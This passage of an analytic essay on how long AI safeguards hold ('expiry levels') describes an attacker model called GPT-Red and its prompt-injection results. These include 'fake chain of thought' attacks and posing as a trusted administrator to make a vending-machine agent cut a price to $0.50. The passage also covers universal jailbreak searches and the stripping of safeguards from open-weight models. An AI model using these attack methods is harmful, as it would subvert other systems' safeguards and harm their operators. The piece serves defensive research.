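Training a model to attack can also move the curve. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker that OpenAI built from GPT-5.5. OpenAI rewarded GPT-Red for successful attacks while rewarding a group of defending models for resisting them and finishing their original tasks. The training took about as much computing as the reinforcement learning for one of the company's recent main models.

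The researchers compared GPT-Red with an ordinary GPT-5.5 on ten data-theft tasks kept out of GPT-Red's training. The two made similar progress on the easy tasks, but GPT-5.5 stalled on the harder ones while GPT-Red kept finding attacks. They would probably score about the same on a science exam, so a curve based on exam scores would miss the difference. A better curve would use a direct measure of skill at attacking safeguards. Developers can test their own models for this skill, but not one that a criminal group or a foreign state has trained in private.

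GPT-Red also showed how attackers can study a target. It practised on a simulation of an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It then posed as a trusted administrator and got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50.

### Does stronger AI help the defenders?

If AI helps developers repair safeguards faster than it helps attackers break them, expiry levels could rise along with capability. GPT-Red is the best evidence from 2026 that this can happen, though it mostly concerns prompt injection.

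OpenAI's summary *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that GPT-Red broke GPT-5.1 in 84% of a set of test scenarios, compared with 13% for human attackers. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. One class of attack, the "fake chain of thought", imitates the model's reasoning so that the model treats the attacker's instructions as its own conclusions. GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of these attacks, and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%. OpenAI found no loss of general ability and no rise in refusals of legitimate requests.

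The gains were smaller on unfamiliar attacks. When Wallace and colleagues left the strongest attacks and whole categories of task out of training, GPT-5.6 resisted from just over 50% to 89% of the attacks, depending on the test. A new attacker trained specifically against GPT-5.6 might do better than GPT-Red, and OpenAI plans to build stronger attackers.

For misuse, the evidence is much weaker. GPT-Red had less training on jailbreaks that seek harmful help. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without its outer safeguards, resisted jailbreaks about as well as GPT-5.5. A likely reason for the difference is that prompt injection breaks a fairly clear rule about whose instructions the model should follow, whereas in misuse the attacker is the user, and a harmful request can look just like a legitimate one.

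OpenAI also used more than 700,000 GPU-hours, or about 80 years on a single GPU, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6. It continues these searches after release. Even so, AISI's testers found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing before the launch.

OpenAI's next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, let through about a fifth as many requests as GPT-5.6 Sol in the company's cyber jailbreak tests. OpenAI checked that jailbreaks from earlier rounds no longer worked, and ran new rounds with its latest automated attackers. Astra came out less than two months after Sol, but in that time OpenAI's rating of its best model's cyber ability rose from High to Critical. If a successful jailbreak of Astra can do more than five times as much harm as one of Sol, the improvement in refusals did not keep up with the increase in potential harm. No published study gives that ratio.

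Developers of hosted models have an advantage over defenders of computer networks because they can update a filter for every user at once, without waiting for thousands of organisations to install the fix. But Panfilov and colleagues cite earlier research on training models to resist attacks, which concluded that attackers gained more than defenders as both sides used more computing power. Davies likewise says that attackers have developed more sophisticated methods each time defenders have made progress. The 2026 results show that AI can raise the expiry level of some safeguards, but they don't yet show that it can keep that level above the models' capabilities.

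### When one attack is enough

A single published attack can suddenly defeat a safeguard at any level of capability, whereas a curve would show the safeguard weakening gradually. Fake chains of thought worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 when an early version of GPT-Red first used them, even though GPT-5.1 was no more capable than it had been the day before.

Keeping the attack secret would probably not have helped for long. Another research group discovered it at about the same time as OpenAI, and participants in the 2025 competition had already used a similar trick.

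A newly discovered attack can also break several companies' safeguards. In the 2025 competition, attacks that worked on the most robust models tended to work on weaker ones too, and the organisers warned that different models' defences could fail together. Dziemian and colleagues found strategies that worked in 21 of their 41 scenarios and on several model families. A company that uses another developer's model as a backup filter may therefore get less protection than it expects.

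Dutch engineers also plan for sudden failure, which is why the Maeslant barrier has a norm for how often it may fail to close. But a crash in the barrier's software doesn't make a storm more likely, whereas attackers seek out safeguards they know are broken. A fault in one barrier also doesn't open the others.

A developer can partly address this problem by stating both the expiry level while no universal jailbreak is in circulation and how long the public would stay safe after someone published one. In the simulation by Clymer and colleagues, that time was three months. For a cyberattack it might be less than a day, in which case the expiry level alone would be of little use.

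### Safeguards that nobody can patch

A third reply is that the idea of an expiry level best fits safeguards that don't change once built. The clearest case is an open-weight model, whose developer has to judge before release whether the safeguard will hold against attack tools developed years later.

Refusal training does have an expiry level, and it lies below the capability of any model dangerous enough to need the safeguard, so estimating it more precisely would achieve little. Casper warns in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* that current defences fail after dozens of steps of adversarial retraining, and that people have deliberately removed the safeguards from 7,000 open models now in circulation. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data lasts longer than refusal training, at least against attackers who cannot easily get that material.

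Even a safeguard that never changes can face new methods of attack. *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* describes work on model safeguards as largely a cat-and-mouse game, in which new attacks follow as soon as new defences appear. A model might withstand every known form of retraining on the day of its release and fail against a new, cheaper form a year later. A dike differs in this respect, because the sea may rise faster than expected but doesn't gain new ways of getting through.

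The reply works better for a biological tool whose developer withholds the code. Apart from a leak, the main threat is that coding agents become good enough to rebuild the tool, and researchers can test each new agent on the same task.

### Where the idea fits

The table ranks the main safeguards by how well the idea of an expiry level fits them. The rankings are judgements based on how quickly developers can repair each safeguard and how it tends to fail.

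| Safeguard | Repair after release | Typical failure | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withholding a tool's code | Hardly possible | Gradual, as coding agents improve | Good |
| Leaving data out of an open-weight model's training | Impossible | Gradual, as retraining gets cheaper and the data easier to find | Good, if the data are hard to get |
| Weight security | Months for software, years for buildings and chips | Gradual for software attacks, sudden if an insider helps | Fairly good, with a separate level for each class of attacker |
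| Identity checks and vetting | Days to months | Gradual as forgeries improve, sudden if someone steals an account | Moderate |
| Refusal training in a hosted model | Usually with a new version of the model | Gradual as attackers' models improve, sudden with a new jailbreak | Moderate, between versions |
| Filter on a hosted model | Often days | Sudden, with a new jailbreak | Poor, unless the developer also states a repair time |
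| Refusal training in an open-weight model | Impossible | Almost immediate | Poor, because it fails at every level that matters |

Each area of misuse needs its own entry because developers can improve safeguards in one and neglect another, as happened between Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5.

Where the idea of an expiry level fits a safeguard well, an early estimate is also more useful. A developer who can repair a filter in five days may do better to spend money on finding jailbreaks than on forecasting when the filter will expire. Weight security can take years to replace, so a developer needs to forecast when it will expire rather than find out from a break-in.
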